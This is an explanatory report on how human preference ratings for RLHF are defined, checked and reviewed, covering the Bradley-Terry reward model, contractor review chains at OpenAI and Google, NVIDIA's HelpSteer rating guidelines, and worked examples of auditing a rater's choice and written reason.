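# Auditing human preference ratings in RLHF: how raters' judgements and written reasons are checked

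## What a preference rating is and who checks it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A person, called a rater, reads two or more answers to the same prompt and records which is better and by how much. This record is a preference rating, and the rater often adds a written reason of a sentence or two. Raters get tired, misread prompts and skip parts of the job, so other people, called reviewers, check some of their work before a developer trains on it. An audit is a planned check that measures a set of ratings against a stated standard, using reviewers, hidden test questions or statistics.

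Developers collect preference ratings because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls preference data a proxy for a target that developers cannot state precisely enough to optimise against. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but no such test shows which of two poems is better. People can usually pick one, and Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies the book, adds that judging an answer is much easier than writing a good one.

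### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF has three steps. First, raters compare answers and choose between them. Second, the developer trains a separate model, called the reward model, to give answers numerical scores that predict which ones the raters chose. Third, the main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Whatever the reward model learned from the raters, including their mistakes, can therefore spread to answers that no rater saw.

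Some developers leave out the reward model. The main alternative is direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the main model directly on the compared pairs (Liu, Wang and colleagues, *How Humans Help LLMs*, 2025). It needs the same ratings, so the problem of checking them remains.

The link between a rater's choice and a reward model's score is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. The derivation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts by assuming that every answer has a hidden strength, a positive number p, and that people's choices reflect these strengths with some noise. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is A's share of the combined strength:

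P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

Strengths have to be positive, while a reward model can put out any number. The textbook therefore writes each strength as p = e^r, where r is the score. The formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, their strengths are e^1.2, about 3.32, and e^0.4, about 1.49. The predicted chance that a rater prefers A is therefore 3.32 / 4.81, or 0.69. This probability depends only on the gap of 0.8 between the scores, so adding ten to both would not change it.

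Training then adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the rater in this example chose A, the penalty is −ln 0.69, about 0.37, and the reward model changes a little. If the rater chose B, the penalty is −ln 0.31, about 1.17, and training raises B's score and lowers A's by a larger amount. The penalty is calculated the same way whether the rater chose carefully or clicked the wrong response by mistake.

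The formula uses only the choice. Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces the rating to a chosen and a rejected answer for training and stores any other scores separately. If so, the strength of the preference and the written reason usually don't reach the reward model, and much of their value lies in letting someone else check the choice.

The formula also assumes more consistency than people show. It gives each answer one number, which puts all answers in a single order. Lambert points out that people's preferences drift during and after the rating work, depend on how the question is framed, and can run in a circle that no set of scores can reproduce, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Some of what looks like rater error when ratings are compared with the reward model may therefore reflect the formula's poor fit to people's preferences.

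### One rating, field by field

Companies that pay for preference ratings keep most of the records private. The record below is invented, but its fields are typical of a comparison task that asks raters for reasons.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "This recipe serves 4 and I'm cooking for 6: 300 g rice, 2 onions, 500 ml stock. What do I need? Just the list, please." |
| Answer A | "450 g rice, 3 onions, 700 ml stock." |
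| Answer B | "Happy to help! For six people, multiply everything by 1.5: 450 g rice, 3 onions and 750 ml stock. Enjoy your meal!" |
| Choice | A |
| Strength | 1 on a five-point scale (A much better) |
| Scores per criterion, 1 to 5 | Accuracy: A 5, B 5. Following instructions: A 5, B 3. Style: A 4, B 4. |
| Written reason | "A gives just the list, which is what the user asked for. B adds a greeting and an explanation nobody needs. The amounts are right in both." |
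| Time spent | 48 seconds |

The strength field uses a Likert scale, a row of graded options running from one extreme to the other. Here, 1 means A is much better, 3 is a tie and 5 means B is much better. Lambert contrasts this with the scale Anthropic used for its early Claude models, which had eight points and no midpoint. On that scale, a rater who finds two answers equally good must still choose one, and the record won't show that the choice meant little. The scale therefore affects which ratings a reviewer can later count as a rater's errors.

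Plenty of preference data has far fewer fields. ChatGPT has shown users two answers side by side to choose between, and many products collect only a thumbs up or down. Such a vote gives a reviewer almost nothing else to check. The fuller record takes more of the rater's time, but it lets a second person compare the choice with the scores, the scores with the reason, and the reason with the answers.

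### The people in the chain

The most detailed current account of this work comes from leaked documents. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, describes how OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the chatbot's replies, under the internal name Project Lily. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, sometimes with a summary of the user's earlier requests. The contractor then summarises what the user seems to want before rating and critiquing a set of generated answers. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* gives the scale as one to seven. Scores on several answers to one prompt amount to preference ratings, since a contractor who gives one answer a 6 and another a 4 prefers the first.

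The summary in the middle lets a reviewer see whether the rater misunderstood the prompt before looking at any scores. Without it, the reviewer could take a while to notice the mistake, because a rater who has misread the prompt may still write a fluent critique and give tidy scores. The invented record above lacks this field, as many comparison tasks do.

OpenAI's guideline, its written instructions for judging answers, covers tone in some detail. Contractors mark answers down for flattery and for ChatGPT presenting itself as a person. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, "I found some information" is acceptable, but an answer that opens "as a chef, I like to" is not. The article also reports that contractors do not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. However, one of the instruction guides that Cox saw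 calls for "helpful and accurate assistance". Before recording a missed error as a defect, or departure from the standard, a reviewer in such a project would need to know how much fact-checking raters are required to do.

Press reports call these contractors "prompt reviewers", but this report calls them raters and uses "reviewers" for the contractors who review other contractors' work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes a document for these reviewers. They write feedback and comments on the work and look for raters who have had an AI do the task, which supplier firms remove people for doing. According to another of the documents, some of these projects involve more than ten thousand contractors. At that size, nobody at OpenAI could know the raters individually, and quality control has to go through layers of people.

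Somebody should also check the reviewer, but public descriptions of this layer are scarce. Liu and colleagues describe an "expert" who inspects a rater's work and may be a manager, an inspector or a senior rater. They note that hiring experts raises the problem of how to assess them. A supervisor can re-examine a reviewer's decisions, but then nobody has checked the supervisor's judgement, so in practice the checking has to stop with someone whose word the company accepts.

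Supplier firms usually employ or contract these people. Two of the contractors in Cox's second report worked for Mercor, a company that hires people to evaluate AI output. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* names Crossing Hurdles as a recruiter for Project Lily, with reported pay above $50 an hour on some assignments. Scale AI and Surge AI are older suppliers that have hired thousands of people to write and grade chatbot answers, according to an article from The Verge and New York Magazine excerpted on beSpacific. A supplier that also employs the reviewers is certifying the ratings it sells, so the buyer has reason to inspect a sample with its own staff, however good the supplier's reviewers are.

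The standard for ratings starts with the AI developer, which is also the last in the chain. According to Lambert, the developer and its supplier sign a contract and then agree on detailed instructions for each task, which outsiders normally never see. OpenAI's labelling instructions for its 2022 model InstructGPT were an early exception. Lambert puts a typical contract at around $500,000, with the data delivered in several batches, and reports that developers throw out much of the early batches while the goals and methods are still changing. Some of the discarded ratings presumably followed instructions that the developer later changed.

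Other companies besides OpenAI have people read and judge conversations. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that Anthropic confirmed it uses human review for users who opt in, and that Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats. It is much less clear how closely these companies' rating and reviewing arrangements resemble OpenAI's.

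### Why the checking is hard

Part of the example record has a right answer, which any reviewer can check with arithmetic. Increasing 500 ml by half gives 750 ml, so answer A has the wrong amount of stock and the last sentence of the written reason is false. If answer A had given 750 ml, the choice would be between the bare list the user asked for and the same list with a greeting and a line of explanation. Most people would probably choose the bare list, but some would find it curt, and it is hard to see how a reviewer could prove them wrong.

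Liu and colleagues identify two differences between preference ratings and older labelling work. The first is that a preference typically has no "true label", because careful people legitimately differ in what they prefer, whereas they can all agree on whether a photograph shows a cat. Liu and colleagues treat the preference on a given comparison as a probability, roughly the share of the whole population that would choose A, and a single rating as one draw from that population. If the share is 69 percent, about 31 percent of raters will choose B even if all of them are careful. A reviewer who prefers A therefore learns very little about a rater from seeing that they chose B.

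Their model of carelessness shows that careless rating is harder to detect when the comparison is close. In the model, a rater judges a share η of comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. The chance of choosing A is therefore η × p + (1 − η) / 2, where p is the chance that a careful rater chooses A. When p is 0.99, a rater who is careful four times out of five chooses A with probability 0.89, about ten percentage points below a fully careful rater. When p is 0.69, the same rater chooses A with probability 0.65, a gap of four points. In three of the four public datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, most comparisons were similarly unclear, at least according to estimates based partly on existing preference models.

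The coin-flip model is a simplification that leaves out raters who consistently favour one kind of answer, for instance the longer one. Their choices may look steady, and each may even seem sensible on its own.

Changing guidelines also make ratings harder to review. Tom's Hardware relays a Project Lily contractor's complaint that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. This is one anonymous person's account, but when guidelines do change, a rating can meet those in force when the rater made it and fail those in force when the reviewer checks it.

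The other feature that Liu and colleagues single out is that the finished model's performance is an aggregate, delayed and noisy sign of any one rater's effort. A developer trains on ratings from many people at once, often mixed with AI-generated data, and then evaluates the model on dozens of measures. Liu and colleagues conclude that judging a rater reliably from the model's performance alone is nearly impossible. If the model turns out too flattering, for example, the evaluation doesn't identify the people whose ratings made it so.

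Lambert observes that because companies keep their RLHF work closed, nobody outside can check whether a trained model reflects the instructions that raters received. He calls the link from data to behaviour largely unaudited. A reviewer inside the company can at least compare the ratings with the guideline, the same rater's other work and other people's judgements.

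## Deciding what counts as a complete and consistent rating

The developer has to write down what a good rating looks like before anyone reviews one. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, gives the example of a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are right, while another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would miss the deadline. Both may be careful, but nobody has told them whether an omission counts as an error. Reviewers of preference ratings could disagree in the same way about a rater who preferred that answer.

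A preference rating is complete if the rater did every required part of the task and considered everything in the answers that bears on the choice. It is consistent if it agrees with the rater's written reason and scores, the guideline, and the rater's judgements of similar cases. These definitions are of little use to reviewers until someone turns them into yes-or-no questions.

### Writing the standard first

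What counts as a complete and consistent rating depends partly on what the developer wants, for example in how raters should treat formatting. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), raters read answers as raw text in a spreadsheet, with the formatting symbols visible, and were told not to let those symbols affect their judgement. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, made formatting the third priority, after instruction-following and correctness. A rater who picks the better-formatted of two otherwise equal answers would be following NVIDIA's guideline but breaking the first study's.

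A small trial run shows where raters have trouble with the draft. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two messages written by an AI agent handled private information better. Before the main collection, they held practice runs and three studies of five raters each. As a result, they simplified the instructions, gave each person fewer items, set minimum lengths for the written reasons and added warnings about contradictory entries.

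Criteria can also easily be too vague or too specific. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students wrote a criterion for each comparison, and the project discarded 23 percent of the samples because their criteria had one of these faults. A criterion such as "the better answer" is too vague because any choice would satisfy it.

If the guideline changes after rating has started, each rating needs to be labelled with the guideline's version number so that the reviewer applies the right version. Tallam recommends rechecking earlier batches whenever someone finds that the guideline lacks a rule.

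### NVIDIA's form and guideline

NVIDIA published an unusually full guideline with its later dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The dataset has more than 40,000 comparisons, each rated by three to five people, from a pool of over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI supplied the raters for general, science and coding prompts, and the company Translated supplied those for other languages.

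The rater first checks for reasons not to rate the task, including real people's personal data, requests for medical or legal advice, and tasks the model could not do, such as opening a web link. If the rater flags any of these, the task ends. Otherwise, the rater scores each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness and completeness, coherence and clarity, complexity of language, verbosity, and overall helpfulness. The rater also ticks boxes for particular faults, such as missing key information, and explains each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words without mentioning the other answer.

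The rater then compares the two answers, choosing from six options that rate one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other. A seventh option, "Neither response is valid", is for pairs so bad that picking a winner is pointless, and a single vote for it removes the comparison from the dataset. Finally, the rater explains the choice in 10 to 50 words.

Raters may use a search engine to check facts but may not use language models. A rating copied from a chatbot would record the chatbot's preference instead of the rater's, and Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, for example, tends to favour its own answers.

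### Completeness as a checklist

NVIDIA's "completeness" score describes the model's answer, whereas the checklist below is about the rater's work:

- Did the rater read both answers to the end?
- Did the rater consider every instruction in the prompt?
- Did the rater check factual claims as far as the guideline requires?
- Did the rater fill in every required field, at the required length?

There is usually little direct evidence that a rater read an answer in full. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, the spreadsheet cut off some long answers, and raters had to expand the cells to see the rest. A written reason that mentions something near the end of a long answer is a good sign that the rater read that far. Time spent is weaker evidence, because a rater can compare two one-line answers in seconds. The form that Tamber and colleagues built warns raters who save an item after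 less than 90 seconds but lets them continue.

To check a rating of how well an answer follows instructions, the reviewer can list the prompt's requirements and compare them with the rater's scores and written reason. NVIDIA's 2024 guideline gives the example of a request for a five-day trip to Portugal focused on surfing. The rater should check that the answer is an itinerary, covers five days in Portugal and includes plenty of surfing. In longer conversations, NVIDIA's raters judge only the last reply, taking into account everything before it.

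Instructions vary widely in how thoroughly raters should check facts. In 2024, NVIDIA instructed raters to search the internet when unsure. Under Google's instructions for its earlier chatbot Bard, quoted in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, raters were to use their current knowledge or a "quick web search" and did not need to do a rigorous fact check. One of Google's training examples concerned doses of a blood pressure drug. A rater who missed a wrong dose after a quick search might have followed the instructions and still given a bad rating.

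The standard also has to fit what raters can see. Tamber and colleagues asked raters to mark answers that left out relevant information, but did not show them the emails and records the AI agent had consulted. Raters noticed omissions mostly when the other answer contained the missing detail. It would be unfair to record a defect against a rater for missing something that neither answer mentioned.

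Software can check that a rating's fields are filled in. The PrivacyAlign form does not save a reason shorter than 12 words, or a ticked fault with a description shorter than six words, but it does accept 12 words of filler as a reason.

### Consistency as a checklist

- Does the written reason support the answer that the rater chose?
- Do the scores fit the choice and its strength?
- Does the choice follow the guideline's order of priorities?
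- Does the rater treat similar cases alike?

NVIDIA made the question about scores almost mechanical by linking the strength of preference to the gap between the two helpfulness scores. The ranges in HelpSteer3-Preference overlap, and together they give these combinations:

| Gap in helpfulness scores | Strengths that fit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Slightly better |
| 1 | Slightly better, or better |
| 2 | Better, or much better |
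| 3 or 4 | Much better |

A rater who selects "Neither response is valid" must give both answers a helpfulness score of 1 or 2. Reviewers also need to know the exceptions. For example, raters tick a box when an answer is out of date, but take no points off if the answer makes clear how recent its information is. A reviewer who expected every ticked box to lower the score would wrongly record these ratings as defective.

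Raters should put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Within correctness, following the instructions comes before factual accuracy. Length and complexity should normally decide the choice only when everything else is equal. Raters also weigh the effect of errors instead of counting them. In NVIDIA's example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets both right but names England. The rater should prefer the first answer, despite its two mistakes, because it answers the user's question correctly.

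A rating that seems contradictory is sometimes defensible. PrivacyAlign's form warns raters who declare a tie after marking different faults in the two answers. But a rater may think the answers are equally bad if one leaks a private detail and the other omits something useful, so Tamber and colleagues let raters override the warning.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets of human scores and found that the typical rater, not just a careless few, treated similar prompts inconsistently. So one mismatch between two similar comparisons is a reason to look again, but too common to count as a defect by itself.

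### Ties and strengths of preference

NVIDIA's form has no option for two equally good answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues wanted raters to look harder for differences instead of avoiding a choice. Their data gives this some support, because when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases. A tie option might have hidden some of those preferences.

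Forcing a choice also makes raters record preferences they don't have. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) models raters who pick at random between answers they find equal, and concludes that a reward model trained on such choices estimates the strength of preferences incorrectly. Ties are common when people can declare them. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers, the median tie rate was 21.1 percent for closely matched models, according to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026).

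NVIDIA asks raters who find two answers equal to slightly prefer the shorter one. A reviewer can easily check whether raters followed this rule, but it replaces random choices with a lean towards short answers. NVIDIA does not train on comparisons where the average preference rounds to zero, which removes many close calls where raters disagreed about which answer was better. But if all the raters find two answers equal and follow the rule, the data will contain a unanimous preference for the shorter one.

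A tie option seems better than a forced choice where the developer can use ties in training, and a reviewer can still question a tie that looks careless. The form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) allows ties and has a separate label, "Both bad / cannot judge". Splitting that label in two would be better, because a reviewer could then tell whether the answers were bad or the rater couldn't judge them.

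Developers don't always use the extra information that more strength levels provide. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Llama 3 team collected four levels, then treated the top two as the same and discarded the rest. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues instead multiplied the training penalty by 1, 2 or 3 according to strength. In the earlier example, where the reward model scored the chosen answer 0.8 higher, the penalty would stay at 0.37 for "slightly better" and rise to 1.11 for "much better". Multiplying the penalty in this way raised accuracy from 91.5 to 92.7 percent on RewardBench, a test of reward models that NVIDIA itself later dropped as flawed and nearly saturated.

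Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that such multipliers are arbitrary, since nothing shows that "much better" should count three times as much as "slightly better". Their method learns the boundaries between these levels from the ratings, and it matched or beat the fixed multipliers and margins in their tests.

Raters also need to mean the same thing by each level. Liu, Pan and colleagues propose telling raters that "slightly better" means 75 percent of the population would prefer that answer. This definition is precise, but a rater can only guess the percentage, and a reviewer can't check the guess from one rating. NVIDIA's measure, the gap between helpfulness scores, is cruder but much easier to check.

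### Free-text and structured reasons

NVIDIA tried loose rules for written reasons before it tried strict ones. HelpSteer2-Preference gave raters a free-text box and very little guidance. In about 7.6 percent of the reasons, raters did not say which answer was better, and in some they called the answers equal, although the form did not allow it. NVIDIA left these out of its collection of reasons.

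The 2025 guideline requires the first sentence of each written reason to name the better answer and the strength of the preference. It also rules out links, lists, first-person statements and vague claims. Under the new limit of one or two sentences, the average reason shrank from 483 characters to 215, and the share of reasons that used words about correctness fell from 67.7 to 49.4 percent. The prompts also changed, so the limit may not explain the whole drop.

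If every written reason starts with a fixed opening, software can compare the reason with the rater's choice. But the opening mostly repeats what the rater has already clicked, so a real contradiction is more likely to appear in the sentence after it. Tick boxes are easier to count than prose, but they don't show why one fault mattered more than another. Having raters tick a few boxes and then write a short reason gives the reviewer both countable answers and an explanation.

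### Whether raters may skip a task

Google's rules on when contractors could skip prompts caused a dispute in December 2024. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a TechCrunch report, contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic could previously skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked. The new instruction was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". They were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the knowledge. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing or if harmful content required a special consent form. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a niche cardiology question, which a contractor with no scientific background could have skipped under the old rules.

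One contractor objected that skipping tasks was supposed to improve accuracy by passing them to someone better qualified. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. It said their ratings, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its algorithms. A spokesperson added that accuracy would not necessarily suffer, because raters were to judge only what they understood.

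Google's argument works for separate scores, since someone who knows no cardiology can still say whether an answer is clearly laid out. It is weaker for an overall verdict, which depends heavily on correctness under a guideline like NVIDIA's, and there the note about missing knowledge helps only if it stays attached to the rating. Letting raters skip freely can also leave hard prompts with too few ratings. In HelpSteer2-Preference, where raters could skip, just under 10 percent of samples had fewer than three usable ratings, partly for this reason. Sending specialist prompts to specialists from the start, as NVIDIA did in 2025, avoids much of the problem but costs more.

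The Guardian returned to Google's raters in an investigation dated 11 September 2025, part of which Casilli (2025) reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, citing the Guardian, reports that many GlobalLogic raters were working to tight deadlines under rapidly changing guidelines. Neither condition makes it easier for raters to judge which parts of a specialist answer they understand.

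### Entry requirements and training

For HelpSteer3-Preference, science raters needed a relevant degree, coding raters needed experience as software engineers, and multilingual raters needed to be fluent in the language. Coding raters also checked whether code had enough comments and followed established styles. Tamber and colleagues recruited raters through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Raters needed a degree, fluent English and at least 200 earlier submissions with a 99 percent approval rate, and each received a guideline and one practice example.

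Qualifications like these don't show that a person can apply a particular guideline. Raters for NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset, from 2023, had to pass a training course and trial assignments before they could join, which comes closer to showing this. Comparisons like the Euro 2024 one would suit such a test, because they reveal who counts errors without weighing them.

Training can also shift how people use the scale. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's raters tended towards "better", while Translated's gave more "slightly better" ratings. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, although the multilingual prompts may have been easier. Using the same worked examples with every supplier would remove one possible cause of such differences.

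### Severity and the pass rule

Some defects matter far more than others. The scale below is an illustration, with examples that use NVIDIA's rules.

| Severity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The choice is probably the wrong way round, or isn't the rater's own judgement | The reason argues for answer B, but the rater chose A |
| Major | The choice may be right, but required work is missing or a value used in training is wrong | Both answers score 4 for helpfulness, but the rater marked A "much better" |
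| Minor | A fault of form that doesn't affect training | The reason includes a link |

A workable rule is to pass a rating if it has no critical or major defects and at most two minor ones. A rating with a major defect goes back to the rater to correct, and one with a critical defect stays out of the training data until someone else has rated the comparison. The limit of two minor defects is arbitrary, and a developer who wants to train a model on the written reasons might set it lower.

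How much an error in strength matters depends on how the developer trains the reward model. If training uses only the chosen and rejected answers, marking A "much better" instead of "slightly better" doesn't affect training, so it is a minor defect. If the developer multiplies the penalty by the strength, the same error makes the rating count three times as much as it should.

Since careful people can prefer different answers, a reviewer should record a defect only after naming the rule that the rater broke.

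## Reviewing a single rating and its written reason

It is safer for a reviewer to judge the two answers before reading the rater's rating and written reason. The reason shows what the rater thought important, but it leaves out whatever the rater overlooked, and a reviewer who reads it first may overlook the same thing. The procedure below is an illustration that applies NVIDIA's rules for raters to the recipe record from the first section.

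### One review from start to finish

The user is scaling a recipe from four people to six and wants "just the list". Answer A gives only the list, while answer B adds a greeting and a line of explanation. The rater marked A as much better.

The reviewer starts with the rater's choice, scores and reason hidden, because seeing a rating can sway the person checking it. The reviewer first lists the prompt's requirements. It asks for only a list of three amounts, each one and a half times the original, so the correct answer is 450 g of rice, 3 onions and 750 ml of stock. Answer A gives only 700 ml of stock, while answer B has the right amounts but includes more than the list. The reviewer then writes down a provisional verdict, perhaps "B slightly better, not sure". The verdict includes the doubt because 50 ml less stock is unlikely to ruin the rice, and another careful person could reasonably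 prefer A.

The reviewer then uncovers the record and checks that it is complete. The rater filled in every field, and 48 seconds is a plausible time to spend on two answers this short.

Next, the reviewer breaks the written reason into separate claims and tests each one.

| Claim in the reason | Result |
|---|---|
| A gives just the list | True |
| The user asked for just the list | True |
| B adds a greeting and an explanation | True |
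| Nobody needs the explanation | An opinion, but the prompt supports it |
| The amounts are right in both | False: A has 700 ml of stock instead of 750 |

Only the last claim takes any arithmetic to check, so the rater probably looked at the amounts without working them out.

The reviewer now checks whether the reason would support the choice and its strength if every claim in it were true, and finds that it would. Under Wang and colleagues' guideline for HelpSteer3-Preference, raters should mark an answer "much better" if it follows all the instructions and the other does not. The rater applied this rule correctly but was wrong about the stock. Without the false claim, the reason still supports choosing A for its format, but not rating it "much better", because A has a fault of its own.

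The rater gave both answers 5 for accuracy because of the same mistake that appears in the written reason, so the agreement between scores and reason is little evidence that either is right. On NVIDIA's scale, a 5 means the answer contains no false information, and a 3 means it mixes correct and incorrect information. A mixes the two, so its accuracy score should be about 3. A then leads by two points on following instructions and trails by two on accuracy. NVIDIA's guideline gives priority to following instructions, so the choice of A is still defensible.

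The reviewer can accept the rating, correct it, return it to the rater or discard it. Reviewers correct only faults of form, such as a link that the guideline forbids, because changing the choice or its strength would record their own preference under the rater's name. The recipe rating has two major defects, a wrong accuracy score and an unsupported strength of preference, so the reviewer returns it to the rater.

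The reviewer should point out the mistake and explain what to do about it, without telling the rater which answer to pick. For example, they might write: "500 ml × 1.5 is 750 ml, but answer A has 700 ml. Please correct the accuracy score and the reason, then reconsider your choice and its strength." The rater may reply with "A slightly better" and explain that the format matters more than a small shortage of stock. The reviewer should accept that, even if they still prefer B.

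### A right choice with a bad reason

Suppose a user asks whether the Nile or the Danube is longer. Answer A is "The Nile." Answer B is "The Danube, which flows about 2,850 km through ten countries to the Black Sea." The rater rates A much better and writes, "A is short and to the point."

The rater's choice and its strength are both right, because B gets the user's only question wrong. But the written reason is about length, and the rater could have given the same reason for a correct two-word answer, "The Danube". Length is also little more than a tie-breaker in NVIDIA's guideline, so the reason supports neither the choice nor its strength.

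The choice alone would pass review, but the reason doesn't show whether the rater checked which river is longer, so the reviewer should return the rating and ask the rater to compare the answers on the facts. The reviewer should also look at some of the same rater's other comparisons in which the shorter answer was worse. If the rater chose the shorter answer there too, the project needs to address a systematic error in favour of shorter answers. If not, the rater probably knew which river is longer and wrote a lazy reason.

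### A good reason with the opposite choice

Another user asks for a vegetarian starter. Answer A suggests smoked salmon on rye bread, and answer B suggests tomato soup. The rater writes, "B is vegetarian. A contains salmon, so it doesn't meet the request." Both claims about the dishes are true, and they clearly support B. But the recorded choice is 1, which means A is much better.

The reviewer should not quietly change the number, even if almost certain that the rater meant 5, because the cause may affect other ratings too. A misclick affects one rating, but a rater who reads the five-point scale backwards has reversed every preference except the ties. The reviewer should therefore check the ratings before and after this one. Since this is a critical defect, the reviewer also sends the comparison to someone else.

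Software can also cause such a mismatch. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset rated by GPT-4. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

### Shortcomings that reviewers catch

The examples in this table are invented.

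| Shortcoming | Example |
|---|---|
| Vague reason | "A is better overall and more helpful." |
| One answer ignored | "A explains the rule clearly and gives a good example." |
| Missed instruction | "B has richer imagery," but the user asked for four lines and B has six |
| Unchecked fact | "B gives the exact date of the treaty," but the date is wrong |
| Reason contradicting choice | "Only B's code runs without an error," but the rater chose A |
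| Strength out of proportion | "Almost identical, but A has one typo fewer," marked "A much better" |
| Stock phrases reused | "Clear, concise and well structured," in 40 of a rater's last 50 reasons |

A missed instruction is the hardest of these to find from the reason alone, because a rater who missed it won't mention it. The reviewer finds it by rechecking the list of requirements made before looking at the rater's record.

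In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found that 97.8 percent of raters' written reasons mentioned both answers. This is weak evidence that raters compared the two, because a reason like "Response 1 is better than Response 2" mentions both without comparing any of their qualities.

Judging whether the strength of a rating fits its written reason can be difficult even for the people who write the guideline. NVIDIA's 2024 guideline includes a sample reason for the middle level, "better", about two short answers on renewable energy. According to the sample, the answers take slightly different angles, and "one could consider" the first one better for its additional information. A strict reviewer would probably expect "slightly better" for that reason.

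A reviewer can spot stock phrases only by reading several of a rater's reasons together. If the guideline prescribes the opening sentence, the reviewer should compare what follows it. Repeated wording may come from habit, or from a chatbot that wrote the reasons for the rater.

### Whether asking for reasons improves judgements

An experiment on web search gives some of the most direct evidence that asking for reasons improves people's judgements. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. In one version of the task, workers gave only their judgement; in another, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. For each version, the researchers collected five judgements on each of 700 pages and compared them with existing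 judgements from TREC, a long-running programme for evaluating search engines.

Asking for an excerpt raised the accuracy of a single judgement from 65 to 80 percent, although the researchers did not use the excerpts to calculate accuracy. Combining the five judgements on each page raised accuracy to 86 percent without excerpts and 92 percent with them.

The 65 percent accuracy for single judgements looks low beside the 86 percent for combined ones. If five judges are each right 65 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right only about 76 percent of the time. McDonnell and colleagues weighted reliable judges more heavily when combining judgements, which can beat a simple majority, but they report that majority voting gave largely similar results. The six-point gain for combined judgements is therefore a safer guide than the fifteen-point gain for single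 ones.

The extra work took experienced workers very little time. Those who completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without. They were only 8 percent of the workers but did about half of the work, and even they needed some practice before the two times converged. McDonnell and colleagues cite an earlier study by Zaidan and others in which trusted annotators took about twice as long when they also had to mark their reasons.

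Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, give a longer account of the same experiment. They suggest that looking for an excerpt makes people think harder, and that finding a plausible one for a random judgement takes at least as much effort as doing the task honestly. They also note that both versions paid five cents, so some workers may have avoided or abandoned the one with excerpts, expecting it to take longer. If careless workers were more likely to leave, accuracy would have risen without anybody thinking harder.

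McDonnell and colleagues also tried a version in which one worker judged the page and copied an excerpt, and other workers, as reviewers, then confirmed or changed the judgement. They report that review corrected 82 percent of the wrong judgements and introduced no new errors. The 82 percent seems to describe four reviewers together, because it would leave 96 percent of judgements correct, which matches their result for one judge and four reviewers. For one judge and one reviewer, they give 85 percent. Experienced reviewers took 26 seconds per page, almost as long as judging it from scratch, so a developer thinking of paying for a review has reason to ask whether a second independent rating would be worth more.

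These results may not fully apply to preference ratings, where people compare two answers and usually explain the choice in their own words. Kutlu and colleagues preferred excerpts because software can check that the words appear on the page, while free text is difficult to check and often isn't a reason for the judgement. A preference form could ask raters to paste the passages that decided their choice. Pasting "700 ml stock" next to "750 ml stock" would have made the error in the recipe record hard to miss. But raters can't paste what an answer leaves out. In the search experiment, workers reported in roughly 10 percent of cases that the page had no text to support their judgement.

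### What raters write about

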